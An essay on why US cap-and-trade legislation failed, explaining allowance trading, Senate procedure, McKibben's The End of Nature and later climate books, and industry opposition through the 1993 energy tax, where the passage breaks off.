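# Popular climate books from 1989 to 2006 and the failure of United States cap-and-trade legislation

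## How a carbon cap works and what a climate bill needs to pass the Senate

Between 1989 and 2006, Bill McKibben, Al Gore and other writers brought global warming to a mass audience in the United States. McKibben published *The End of Nature* in 1989, and Gore's film and book *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Public worry about warming peaked in Gallup's polling in 2007. Both main candidates for president in 2008, Barack Obama and John McCain, favored a law to cap carbon emissions, and the House of Representatives passed a cap bill 219 to 212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on it, and Majority Leader Harry Reid gave up trying to pass a cap in July 2010.

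In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) called the failure of cap-and-trade legislation "quite unsurprising" in one respect, because a climate bill needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and many Democrats came from states that depended on coal or oil. She thought the failure deserved a long post-mortem anyway, because the bill's supporters had picked a policy that they expected some Republicans to like, but no Republican senator would back any version of it.

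### Two plants and 140 allowances

A cap-and-trade law limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms buy and sell them. A firm under the cap must hold one permit, or allowance, for every ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent that it emits.

Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons a year, and a legislature wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 140. Cutting a ton costs $10 at plant A, perhaps because the owner can switch to a cleaner fuel, and $50 at plant B. The simplest rule would require each plant to cut 30 tons. This would cost A's owner $300 and B's owner $1,500, for a total of $1,800.

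Now suppose the government gives each owner 70 allowances and permits trade. B's owner is 30 allowances short and would pay up to $50 for each, since that is what cutting a ton would cost. A's owner can free up an allowance by spending $10 on a cut, so any price above $10 is worth taking. If they settle on $30, Plant A cuts all 60 tons for $600, which leaves it emitting 40 tons with 30 allowances to spare. Its owner sells those for $900 and ends up $300 better off than before the law. Plant B still emits 100 tons, and its owner pays $900 for allowances instead of the $1,500 that equal cuts would have cost. Total emissions are 140 tons, the same as under equal cuts, but the cuts cost $600 instead of $1,800.

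Each owner is $600 better off than under equal cuts, because $30 happens to lie midway between their costs. At $12 nearly all of the saving would go to B's owner. The price decides who gets the gain from trading and has no effect on how many tons the plants emit. In a market with many firms nobody haggles over it: the price settles at the cost of the most expensive ton that somebody still has to cut, which is how Brookings (2016) derives it, from a rising curve of abatement costs. (If every seller could cut at $10 and had cuts to spare, competition would push the price down towards $10.)

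Many cap-and-trade bills also allow offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the capped sectors. A firm can use them in place of allowances. If a farmer can store a ton of carbon in trees for $5, B's owner would rather buy that ton than pay $30 for an allowance. The trees make up for B's emissions only if the farmer would not have planted them anyway.

### Who pays

The government could also auction the allowances, and here the money moves a great deal while the emissions do not move at all.

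| | Plant A's owner | Plant B's owner | Government | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant cuts 30 tons, no trading | pays $300 | pays $1,500 | nothing | $1,800 |
| 70 free allowances each, traded at $30 | gains $300 | pays $900 | nothing | $600 |
| 140 allowances auctioned at $30 | pays $1,800 | pays $3,000 | receives $4,200 | $600 |

If the government auctions the allowances, plant A still makes all the cuts, for the same $600. The $4,200 that the allowances are worth goes to the treasury, instead of to the owners as it does when the allowances are free. Congress could even give all 140 allowances to B's owner. A's owner would then buy 40 of them, and each plant would emit the same amount as under an auction.

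Both owners can, however, pass these costs on to their customers. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of legislation for Congress. Its brief *Trade-Offs in Allocating Allowances for CO2 Emissions* (2007) calls it a common misconception that free allowances would keep consumer prices down. A firm that uses a free allowance gives up the $30 it could have had by selling it, so it charges its customers for that ton as if it had bought the allowance. The office's director, Douglas Elmendorf (2009), told senators that consumers would bear most of the cost whether or not the allowances were free. He also said that a cap-and-trade program could not succeed without the price increases, because higher prices are the main reason businesses and households would cut emissions.

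Poorer households would feel this more. For a 15 percent cut in emissions the Congressional Budget Office put the yearly cost at $560 for the average household in the poorest fifth, or 3.3 percent of its income, and at $1,800 in the richest fifth, or 1.7 percent. (It called these figures illustrative, and they assume that firms pass on every dollar.)

Producers make a windfall if they get allowances for free and their customers still cover the cost of them. The brief cites an estimate that a 23 percent cut in emissions, with every allowance going free to coal, oil and gas producers, would double the share values of oil and gas companies and raise those of coal companies more than sevenfold. Less than 15 percent of the allowances' value would be enough to offset shareholders' net losses. The government could sell the rest and use the money to cut taxes, which might halve the policy's cost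 to the economy, or it could send the money to households. Each dollar can go to only one of these uses. The Congressional Budget Office expected carbon allowances to be worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year by 2020. In later testimony, the office pointed out that giving a firm allowances it can readily sell is economically the same as auctioning them and giving the firm the proceeds, though voters are probably less likely to notice the free allowances.

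### The sulfur dioxide market of 1990

Congress had already set up one such market, proposed by a Republican president, George H. W. Bush. In 1990 he signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that capped emissions of sulfur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that turns into acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces the program's design and results. From 1995 the program covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States, under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Owners could save unused allowances for later years. Those whose emissions exceeded their allowances owed a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and monitors measured emissions continuously, so almost all owners complied.

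Congress gave the sulfur allowances away. Utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought an auction, and nobody at the time pressed the economists' case for using auction revenue to cut taxes. At the time, regulators set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, so policymakers assumed that the value of free allowances would reach customers and not shareholders. Consumer prices rose anyway, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Schmalensee and Stavins add that the pattern of emissions after trading does not depend on who received the allowances first, at least where trading is cheap and easy. Congress could therefore distribute them in whatever way won the most votes without increasing sulfur emissions.

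Sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by a quarter. Schmalensee and Stavins collect estimates that the program cost between 15 and 90 percent less than conventional regulation would have. About a third of the early cuts came from railroad deregulation rather than the program. Congress had deregulated rates years before, which made it cheap to ship low-sulfur coal east from Wyoming and Montana. The market did not last. In 2008 a federal court struck down a Bush administration rule that had built on it, and the replacement rules restricted trading between states. Allowances that had sold for more than $1,200 in 2005 went for 56 cents at the government's 2012 auction.

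The sulfur program was also much smaller than a carbon cap would be, which weakened it as a precedent. At the 2004 auction price of $273, a year of sulfur allowances was worth about $2.4 billion. Even the low end of the budget office's range for carbon is twenty times that. A carbon cap would also cover motor fuel and factories, while the sulfur program applied almost entirely to the power industry.

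### The route through Congress

A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, and its leaders can limit debate. Three days after the House passed the climate bill, *House Passes Comprehensive Clean Energy and Climate Change Bill* (2009), a note to clients from the law firm Faegre Drinker, described the bill's fate in the Senate as "anything but certain".

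The Senate has no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and force a vote in favor of a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster a bill by continuing to debate it, or by making it known that they will. The Congressional Research Service guide *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains how senators can limit debate through a vote called cloture. Sixteen senators file a cloture motion, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards. The motion needs the votes of three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. If it passes, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can usually force this process twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The same thresholds applied in March 2010, while the climate bill was pending (Congressional Research Service 2010).

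Forty-one senators can block most bills, and they seldom have to talk all night to do it. A majority leader who counts fewer than 60 supporters may not call the bill up, and may use the time for something that can pass, so a bill can fail without any senator voting against it.

The Senate can avoid a filibuster through budget reconciliation. Under a 1974 law, Congress can use its yearly budget resolution to instruct committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate can debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so no one needs 60 votes to end debate. The Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), any senator can ask the chair to strike a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or one whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose, and it takes 60 votes to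 save the provision. Selling allowances raises revenue, so much of a cap-and-trade law might have survived this rule. A requirement that utilities get some of their power from renewable sources seems much harder to include.

The Senate never tested whether a carbon cap could pass through reconciliation, because most senators voted against using it. Democrats held 58 seats in the spring of 2009, as Grist (2009) reported, so reconciliation would have let them pass a cap without any Republicans. On April 1 Mike Johanns, a Republican from Nebraska, offered an amendment against using it for cap-and-trade, and the amendment passed 67 to 31. The Washington Times (2009) counted 26 Democrats alongside all 41 Republicans, and attributed the split among Democrats to fears for coal-producing states. A second report in The Washington Times (2009) noted that the amendment did not bind the negotiators who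 would write the final budget, but the vote had already shown how many Democrats opposed the approach. Later that month Congress adopted the final budget with reconciliation instructions in it, and Democrats used them in March 2010 for part of Obama's health care reform. They could have tried the same for climate if enough of them had wanted to.

The 60-vote rule is still in force. Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* reports that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, kept it through 2025 and 2026 although President Trump pressed him to scrap it. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January 2027, disagree about changing it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) notes that Trump could veto any bill a simple majority passed before 2029.

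### Terms for the politics

The rules determine how many votes a bill needs. Political scientists have terms for describing why senators and voters take the sides they do.

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among a voter's concerns, as distinct from the voter's opinion about it. Someone can tell a pollster that warming is a serious threat and still vote on jobs. Skocpol notes that when the economy collapsed in late 2008, the environment fell on the public's list of priorities, as did other concerns such as health care.

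An *elite cue* is a signal from a party's politicians or media that its supporters use to form their own view. Few people have time to study how allowances work, but a Republican voter who heard the party's Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, call the plan a "new national energy tax" after the Johanns vote could quickly form an opinion of it.

*Partisan sorting* occurs when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 by 89 to 11. Eighty-seven percent of Senate Republicans voted for them, as did roughly the same share of House Republicans. By Schmalensee and Stavins's count, 4 percent of House Republicans voted for the 2009 climate bill.

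A policy has *concentrated costs and diffuse benefits* when its costs fall heavily on a few organized groups while its benefits are spread thinly over many people. Those groups have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while most of the people who would benefit have little reason even to follow the debate. Coal fits this pattern. The industry employed some 80,000 people, and the study behind the budget office's 23 percent case found that coal companies would lose 54 percent of their stock value without compensation and that coal output would fall by about 40 percent in the long run. But a carbon cap does not fit the pattern neatly, because every household would also pay a little more for power and gasoline.

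*Free riding* means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, while others pay. A country that cuts its carbon emissions bears the expense, but every other country shares the benefit, including those that did nothing. Free riding was a much smaller problem with acid rain, because the worst-polluting plants were in the United States, where one law could reach them, and so were most of the forests and lakes that Congress wanted to protect.

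## The End of Nature and the climate books that followed it, 1989 to 2006

On June 23, 1988, a very hot day in Washington, James Hansen testified before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources while drought was ruining crops across much of the country. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, where he and his colleagues simulated the climate on computers. In his statement, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), he concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to make summer heat waves more likely.

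Hansen was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real, though people often quote him as 99 percent sure that pollution had caused it. The world was about 0.4 degrees Celsius warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average, and he put the odds of a chance warming that large at about 1 percent. His argument for the cause was that his models predicted about as much warming as thermometers had recorded. He also told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. The wire report that ran at the time, reprinted in the Associated Press' *AP Was There* (2018), included that caveat in its first sentence. Twenty years after the testimony, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him as "99 percent certain" that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

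Hansen described heat waves in terms of probability. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked in the hottest third between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in that period was 33 percent. His model put the chance for Washington in the 1990s at 55 to 70 percent, and he thought an ordinary person would notice the difference.

Within weeks several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Columbia Magazine, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, was promising international action. The climatologist Stephen Schneider remarked that nature had done more for the notoriety of global warming in fifteen weeks than he and his allies had done in fifteen years. The reviewer who quoted him in The New York Review of Books in December 1989 worried that if a few hot summers could alarm people, a few cool ones might make them indifferent again.

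### The end of an idea

Bill McKibben read the predictions that summer. He had been a staff writer at The New Yorker and had moved to a house in the Adirondack Mountains, about twelve miles from the nearest town. The magazine published his essay "The End of Nature" on September 11, 1989 (All Our Yesterdays, *September 11, 1989*, 2024), and Random House published the book at the end of the month.

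McKibben's account of the science was orthodox for its time. Carbon dioxide traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the earth would warm if there were more of it, and by the late 1980s the atmosphere contained about 25 percent more than in Arrhenius's day. McKibben expected temperatures to rise three to eight or nine degrees Fahrenheit over the next century. He admitted that the timing was very uncertain but thought it foolish to wait for proof, and compared doubters to people who deny that a woman is pregnant because she has not yet given birth. He was skilled at making averages concrete. Omaha would have fifty days a year above 95 degrees instead of thirteen. The Colorado River would lose nearly a third of its flow if the world warmed by two degrees Celsius.

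By "nature" McKibben meant "a certain set of human ideas about the world and our place in it", most importantly the idea that nature is separate from people and carries on without them. Until recently, he thought, human damage had been local and could stop. Air force jets disturbed the quiet behind his house every day, but the quiet returned when they left. Carbon dioxide is different because it changes the weather everywhere, including places where nobody lives. He gave an example on Illinois public radio that November, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Focus; The End of Nature*. If he walked out of his back door into a hundred thousand acres of wilderness and it was 70 degrees instead of 65 because of car exhaust, he would be standing in the equivalent of a heated room. Even the rain would be partly a human product. "Nature's independence is its meaning", he wrote, so once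 that independence has gone, nature in this sense is over, even if the trees survive.

McKibben feared that people would respond to global warming by taking more control of nature. They might put giant umbrellas in orbit to shade the earth, or engineer crops and animals to stand the heat. This would be a "second end of nature", and he thought it was the easy and obvious path. The alternative was for people to restrain their numbers and appetites to leave room for the rest of creation.

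The obvious objection is that human beings are part of nature and so cannot end it. McKibben dismissed this as semantic, since hikers who find a hillside of spruce killed by acid rain do not feel they are seeing a natural event. David Graber (1989), in *Mother Nature as a Hothouse Flower*, made a better objection. Graber, a National Park Service biologist who loved wild places as much as McKibben did, denied that anybody had crossed a line, writing, "There was no magic moment". Industry had been contaminating the whole planet for two centuries, bomb tests had left radioactive traces on every part of its surface, and the pesticide DDT had reached the Antarctic ice. Mike Hulme (2024), who has studied climate since the 1980s, goes further in *My 1989 'Climate Book of the Year'*. He finds McKibben mourning the separation of people from nature on one page and calling it a mistake on another, and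 if it was a mistake, there was nothing to lose. The journalist Michael Pollan had said something similar in 1995. Gilman, in *Media Influences*, reports that McKibben replied ten years later, accepting the challenge but still thinking his idea correct because the same minds that let people dominate nature also let them decide not to.

That reply seems stronger than the original thesis because it doesn't depend on a date when nature ended, so Graber's point about DDT doesn't apply to it. None of these objections weakens the case for cutting emissions, and Graber thought the changes were just as tragic even though they were gradual.

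The thesis is in tension with the kind of law that Congress later considered. In *The End of Nature*, McKibben complained that nature had become "a category like the defense budget or the minimum wage", something for people to work out among themselves. A carbon cap treats the atmosphere this way, as a budget for Congress to set. A reader who fully agreed with the book might support a cap as necessary, but would struggle to be enthusiastic about it.

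### What McKibben asked for

McKibben made one unqualified demand, that people "cut back immediately on our use of fossil fuels", and he thought no other future was open to them until they did. He gave no figure for the cut in that sentence and no method of enforcing it. Graber added in a review that, barring some technology that did not yet exist, the cuts would require reversing industrial growth, not just ending it.

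He and his wife already rode bicycles instead of taking long holidays by car, kept their house at 55 degrees and tried to grow more of their own food. He told radio listeners to heat less, drive less and buy smaller cars. But he did not think this would be enough even if many people did it. "There are no personal solutions", he wrote, because the gases that would kill the Adirondack trees came from everywhere.

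In *The End of Nature*, McKibben argued that governments would have to act. He praised a recent United Nations speech in which Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, supported limits on carbon dioxide. By his count, 57 of the 60 countries at a recent international meeting wanted some kind of cap, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan did not. In November 1989, at a conference in the Netherlands, the United States refused to commit to stabilizing emissions by 2000. Bush administration officials said the subject needed more research. The White House conference that President Bush had promised for his first year had not met. McKibben thought it absurd to expect people in poverty to give up a slightly better life because of the greenhouse effect, so he concluded that rich countries would have to live with less.

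The reviewers who set out these proposals do not mention McKibben backing any of the carbon dioxide bills that members of Congress had introduced the year before. This left his readers with little to ask for. The New York Review's critic contrasted climate change with the depletion of the ozone layer, which had led to a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. The treaty limited one family of chemicals, for which manufacturers could find substitutes, and DuPont was willing to stop making them once it had the alternatives. Fossil fuels were part of almost everything people did. McKibben recognized this, and said of cars and power plants that "they are our lives".

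### Reception, and the claim to be first

Kirkus Reviews (1989) compared the importance and likely impact of *The End of Nature* with those of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, and *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell's 1982 book on nuclear war. Nicholas Wade, a member of The New York Times editorial board, was less enthusiastic in *The Sky Is Melting* (1989). He thought McKibben trusted the computer models too much, and he pointed out that most climatologists would not yet say that any greenhouse warming had begun. Hansen was an exception. Wade expected technology and adaptation to be the right answer, probably even to warming. Yet he agreed that a debate that gave no weight to a rain forest's beauty was flawed, and he thought McKibben deserved a hearing.

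Several other reviewers were friendly on the whole but objected to McKibben's remedy because of the people it would hurt. The reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1989) admired the prose but noted that a general cutback in technology would most hurt people without a house in the mountains, meaning America's poor and the citizens of poor countries. The New York Review's critic thought that McKibben's sympathy for the rights of rivers and bears led him, perhaps without his realizing it, to an inhumane position. The critic still wanted the government to develop other energy sources and improve efficiency, and said that the Bush administration lacked the courage to do even that.

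The book reached a large audience for its subject. Christianity Today's *Who's Radical?* (2014) calls it a bestseller but gives no sales figure. McKibben said in November 1989 that publishers in 12 or 13 foreign countries would release it in 1990. Gilman reports translations into nearly 20 languages, and McKibben later told an interviewer he thought there had been 24.

General readers already had books on global warming before *The End of Nature*, although many writers, including Gilman and YES! Magazine's *The Food for Health Issue* (2013), call it the first. McKibben himself went further in Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"* (2019), where he called it "the first book about climate change". Hulme notes that Schneider and the British science writer John Gribbin had written for lay readers in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1989 The New York Review discussed Schneider's recent *Global Warming*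 alongside McKibben's book. Stewart Boyle and John Ardill published *The Greenhouse Effect* the same year, a practical guide that listed steps for individuals and governments. Hulme's more modest claim holds up better. He says McKibben wrote the first popular book that was mainly about what climate change means, with the science in a supporting role. Hulme thinks this helps explain its success, although he considers the lament for a lost Eden an unhelpful way to frame the problem.

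### "People will read this and be all set"

McKibben has described several times what he expected of the book in 1989. He told Woodside, who profiled him for Nature Reports Climate Change in 2010, that he had thought "People will read this and be all set". In a Big Think interview from about the same time, he said he had believed that people would read the book and then "act and solve the problem". He gave the fullest version in a 2013 documentary, which David Biddle quotes in *A Bestselling Author Moves from Writing to Activism*: "I'll write my book, people will read it, and then they'll change." Campaigners call an account of how an action is supposed to produce a result a theory of change. In McKibben's, readers would learn the facts, and governments would then do what the facts required.

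These memories date from two decades later and may make the young McKibben seem simpler than he was. The 1989 radio interview partly supports them. He told the host that people were finally ready to do something, that leaders were waking up and that the environmental movement could resume after the interruption of the Reagan years. But he also said that scientists had correctly warned 25 years earlier that acid rain was destroying trees and that the government still hadn't acted, which should have worried him. Congress passed the sulfur dioxide program a year later, so by McKibben's dating it took about a quarter of a century to get from warning to law on a problem that came largely from power plants.

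He later decided that he had misunderstood the fight. All Our Yesterdays quotes a 2014 interview in which he said that the scientists "had won the argument but were going to lose the fight", because the fight was about power and the fossil fuel industry was the richest industry there was. Good books mattered, he told Biddle in 2015, but they "don't get you over the finish line". He said that James Baldwin and other Black writers could not end racial injustice by themselves either, and that it took movements. He led a protest walk across Vermont in 2006, organized some 1,400 local demonstrations for April 14, 2007, and went on to found the climate campaign 350.org. By the time he spoke to Big Think, he also had a more specific request, that Congress put a price on carbon dioxide and return the money to taxpayers in a monthly check.

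Under the revised theory, a rich opponent is to blame, and there certainly was one. But The End of Nature, McKibben's first book, contains another explanation that he has stressed less since. If fossil fuels are part of everyone's daily life, a politician who wants to restrict them has to worry about ordinary voters as well as coal companies, and defeating the industry would not change that. A price on carbon with a monthly check to households is at least a partial answer, but McKibben had not yet arrived at that idea in 1989.

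### Four later books

The writers who followed McKibben had different backgrounds. Al Gore was a Democratic senator from Tennessee when he published *Earth in the Balance* in 1992, and he became Bill Clinton's running mate that summer. Ross Gelbspan, who wrote *The Heat Is On* (1997), was a former reporter and editor at The Boston Globe. Tim Flannery, who wrote *The Weather Makers* (2005), was an Australian zoologist. Elizabeth Kolbert based *Field Notes from a Catastrophe* (2006) on articles she had written for The New Yorker.

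| Author and year | What the author blames | Readers the author seems to want | What the author asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKibben, 1989 | A way of life built on fossil fuel | People who care about wild places | Immediate cuts in fossil fuel use, and humility |
| Gore, 1992 | A civilization that has lost its connection to the earth | Voters and other politicians | A worldwide program of aid, treaties and new technology, with a carbon tax |
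| Gelbspan, 1997 | Coal and oil companies that spread doubt | People who think that scientists are evenly split | Public money for renewable energy instead of fossil fuels |
| Flannery, 2005 | Emissions, above all from burning coal | Households that want to do something | Deep cuts by 2050, starting at home |
| Kolbert, 2006 | Governments that know the facts and do not act | People who want to see the evidence | No program |

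Gore had been pressing the issue for more than a decade. At a House hearing in March 1981 he asked a Department of Energy physicist whether the government urgently needed research on whether warming had begun, and the physicist answered "No". In the book Gore shared McKibben's sense that the crisis was partly spiritual, but as a legislator he also offered policies. He wanted a "Global Marshall Plan", named after the American program to rebuild Europe after 1945. It would help stabilize the world's population, spread clean technology to poor countries and change the way economists account for environmental damage. He also proposed taxing carbon and cutting other taxes to match, and replacing the internal combustion engine over about 25 years.

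Gelbspan had a different explanation for why McKibben's warning had failed. He argued that the public had never properly heard it, because fossil fuel companies were funding a small number of dissenting scientists and reporters were giving those scientists equal time. The radio host who interviewed McKibben in 1989 had admitted that journalists find one scientist who says one thing and another who says the opposite, and end up telling people nothing. If Gelbspan was right, readers needed to know who was funding the dissenters as well as what the science showed.

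Flannery put more weight on what readers could do. He described species already in trouble, including Costa Rica's golden toad, which had vanished, and closed with a checklist for cutting household emissions. McKibben had thought household savings were mere gestures, but Flannery believed they could add up, particularly if people bought electricity from renewable sources. Kolbert gave her readers almost no instructions. She made her case through reporting from the Greenland ice sheet, the Netherlands and an Alaskan village that was losing its land to the sea. She waited until the very end to observe that a technologically advanced society seemed to be choosing "to destroy itself".

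None of the four books argued for a particular bill. Gore came closest, but his proposed tax was one part of a global program, and readers had no specific bill to ask a senator to support. The omission is more striking in the later books, because the Senate had twice rejected a cap-and-trade bill by the time Kolbert's appeared. Neither she nor Flannery built a book around passing one, which was a fair choice for a reporter and a zoologist. But a reader could finish any of the four books very alarmed and still have no view on allowances or offsets.

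### What the polls can show

In May 1989, four months before *The End of Nature* came out, Gallup first asked Americans how much they worried about "the greenhouse effect" or global warming. Thirty-five percent said a great deal and another 28 percent a fair amount. The book cannot have caused this concern, and Hansen, the summer of 1988 and the news coverage that followed are much more likely sources. The poll also came soon after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, which probably made people more worried about the environment in general.

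When Gallup asked again in April 1990, about seven months after publication, 30 percent said they worried a great deal. The drop is not much larger than sampling error, and it would be unfair to judge the book by it, but if the book had caused widespread public alarm, the share would be expected to rise.

No national poll could have measured the book's effect. Even if half a million of the roughly 180 million adults in the United States had read *The End of Nature*, and every one of them had moved from mild worry to a great deal of it, the share of adults who worried a great deal would have risen by only about 0.3 points. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three. Asking people whether they had read the book would have helped little, since most people who buy such a book are already worried. A book can also work indirectly, through the journalists, teachers and politicians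 who read it, and this may be how McKibben mattered most. But those readers had also heard Hansen, lived through the summer of 1988, and seen Time name the "endangered Earth" its planet of the year in January 1989. Gallup had no earlier reading to compare with May 1989, so its polls cannot show how much even Hansen's testimony had changed opinion.

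## Industry opposition and the first Senate votes, 1989 to 2005

On June 23, 1989, a year to the day after Hansen's testimony, a group of American companies and trade associations announced that they had formed the Global Climate Coalition. They wanted it to be "the focal point for business participation" in climate research and policy. McKibben's *The End of Nature* reached bookstores three months later. According to research cited in *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022), the founders were reacting to what they saw as Hansen's alarmism. They also wanted to avoid mandatory limits on carbon dioxide like those that the Montreal Protocol had just set for ozone-destroying chemicals.

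The coalition began as a committee of the National Association of Manufacturers with 16 members. It had 43 by late July and 79 two years later. Shell, Texaco and Amoco were among the founders, but oil and gas companies averaged only 15 percent of the membership, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries averaged 45 percent. These figures only count members, and Brulle notes that nobody knows who held power inside the coalition. An executive from DuPont, which had accepted the ozone treaty, presented the coalition's case at its first congressional hearing.

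### The opponents' case

The coalition argued, with little change over the next decade, that the science was too uncertain to justify limits. In a 1994 report, it cited scientists who thought that the models did not match the record of past climates, that changes in the sun might matter more than carbon dioxide, and that many effects of warming could be good. It wanted more research and a comparison of costs and benefits before governments acted.

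The coalition's second argument was cost. A study it commissioned in 1989 estimated that cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. The claim that households would pay was fair, but the coalition's studies were one-sided. One of their main authors later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately neglected the costs of doing nothing.

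The third argument, that it was futile for the United States to act alone, seems the strongest. The country emitted roughly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide, so a 20 percent cut would have lowered the world total by about 5 percent, and growth in other countries could soon have cancelled that. But that is a reason to want an agreement that binds every country, and the coalition opposed binding limits abroad as well as at home. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, it insisted that poor countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle thinks it did so because it knew the poor countries would refuse. The resulting treaty had no binding limits. The coalition urged the Senate to approve it, and the Senate did so by voice vote that October.

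### What the coalition's scientists told it

The coalition's members staffed its science committee with their own employees. In December 1995 one of the committee's chairmen, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil, drafted a primer on climate change. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his view that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on climate, "is well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also reviewed the theories of dissenting scientists, including Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and found them "not convincing". Members cut those pages before the primer became public. Also in December 1995, the coalition's bulletin cited Michaels and Lindzen to support the view that warming was natural.

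Brulle slightly overstates the draft by reading it as a finding that human-driven climate change was an established fact. Bernstein's sentence is about the physics and the *potential* effect of emissions, so someone could accept it and still doubt that humans had caused the warming to date. *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), by the Climate Investigations Center, uses internal papers to show that the committee took roughly this position in the version it approved. But the cut pages are hard to excuse, because the coalition kept publicizing arguments that its own expert had examined and rejected.

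The New York Times first reported this story in 2009 and then had to qualify it. Its editors learned that the coalition had issued a later version of its public background paper, with language that matched the committee's conclusion, the Society of Environmental Journalists reported. So the coalition did not ignore its scientists entirely, but it kept stressing natural causes until at least 1999, according to the Climate Investigations Center.

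By then the coalition had also attacked the scientist Ben Santer by name. He was the lead author of the chapter behind the December 1995 conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on climate. The coalition sent reporters a memo accusing the panel of "scientific cleansing", claiming that edits to the chapter had removed expressions of doubt. *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes an organized effort to discredit the report. The panel's chairman called the charges completely unjustified, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October.

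### Think tanks and their books

The coalition's public relations firm belonged to E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the industry campaign against *Silent Spring* three decades earlier. By the 1990s opponents were also writing books, most of which came out of conservative think tanks, nonprofit groups that research and promote policies such as free markets and limited government. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, stress that ideology drove much of the opposition, alongside companies defending their markets. The think tanks' later conduct supports this, since they carried on when oil companies began to leave the coalition and complained that business was breaking ranks.

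Three researchers measured the link between conservative think tanks and books that denied or played down environmental problems, from climate change to pesticides. They searched online bookstores, bibliographies and reviews and found 141 such books in English published between 1972 and 2005. They counted a book as linked if its author was affiliated with a conservative think tank or a think tank's press had published it, and 130 of the books, or 92 percent, met this test. Six of the books dated from the 1970s and 14 from the 1980s, while 81 percent had appeared since 1992. The researchers attribute the increase to the Rio summit and the end of the Cold War, which they argue left conservatives in need of a new opponent. They also checked the websites of 50 conservative think tanks with an interest in the environment and found that 45 promoted environmental skepticism.

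The count shows where the books came from, but not who read them or whether they changed anyone's mind, because the researchers collected no sales figures or opinion data. They also did not count books on the other side, so a reader cannot tell whether 92 percent is unusual for political books. An affiliation could also have followed a book, if a think tank hired an author whose views it liked. The researchers thought it reasonable to conclude that the think tanks had helped to weaken American environmental policy. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on other evidence, such as skeptics' access to reporters and congressional hearings.

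Dunlap and Jacques (2013), in *Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks*, looked only at climate and found 108 denial books published through 2010. These books were again strongly linked to conservative think tanks, though the link was weaker among the growing number of self-published books.

Brulle argues that the opponents had less money than the environmental groups but spent it on politics. The coalition fits this description, with recorded spending of $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001, a small sum for a national lobby. The Climate Investigations Center counts $63 million that the coalition's member companies gave separately to members of Congress between 1989 and 1999, though companies give to politicians for many reasons besides climate.

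Totals for the two movements are much harder to interpret. Brulle put the average yearly income of the groups opposing climate action at just over $900 million, but Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* notes that much of this went to other issues. The Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of his work, estimated that only 5 to 6 percent went to climate science. It also accused him of a double standard. When another researcher, Matthew Nisbet, added up environmental groups' spending the same way, Brulle objected that those groups "don't spend a lot of their funding on politics". That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own total, so neither total shows which side spent more on the politics of climate.

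### The 1993 energy tax

President Clinton proposed an energy tax in February 1993, mainly to reduce the deficit. It would have taxed fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The rate was about 26 cents per million BTU, and more than twice that for oil, which would have added about 7.5 cents to a gallon of gasoline. The tax was crude as a climate policy because coal and natural gas would have paid the same rate, though coal releases nearly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of heat. Gore, now vice president, had called for a tax on carbon. That would have fallen hardest on coal states such as West Virginia, whose senator Robert Byrd chaired the Appropriations Committee.

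The National Association of Manufacturers and the American Petroleum Institute campaigned against the tax, and the administration tried to save it by granting exemptions. The House passed it in May as part of the budget, 219 to 213, with no Republican votes.

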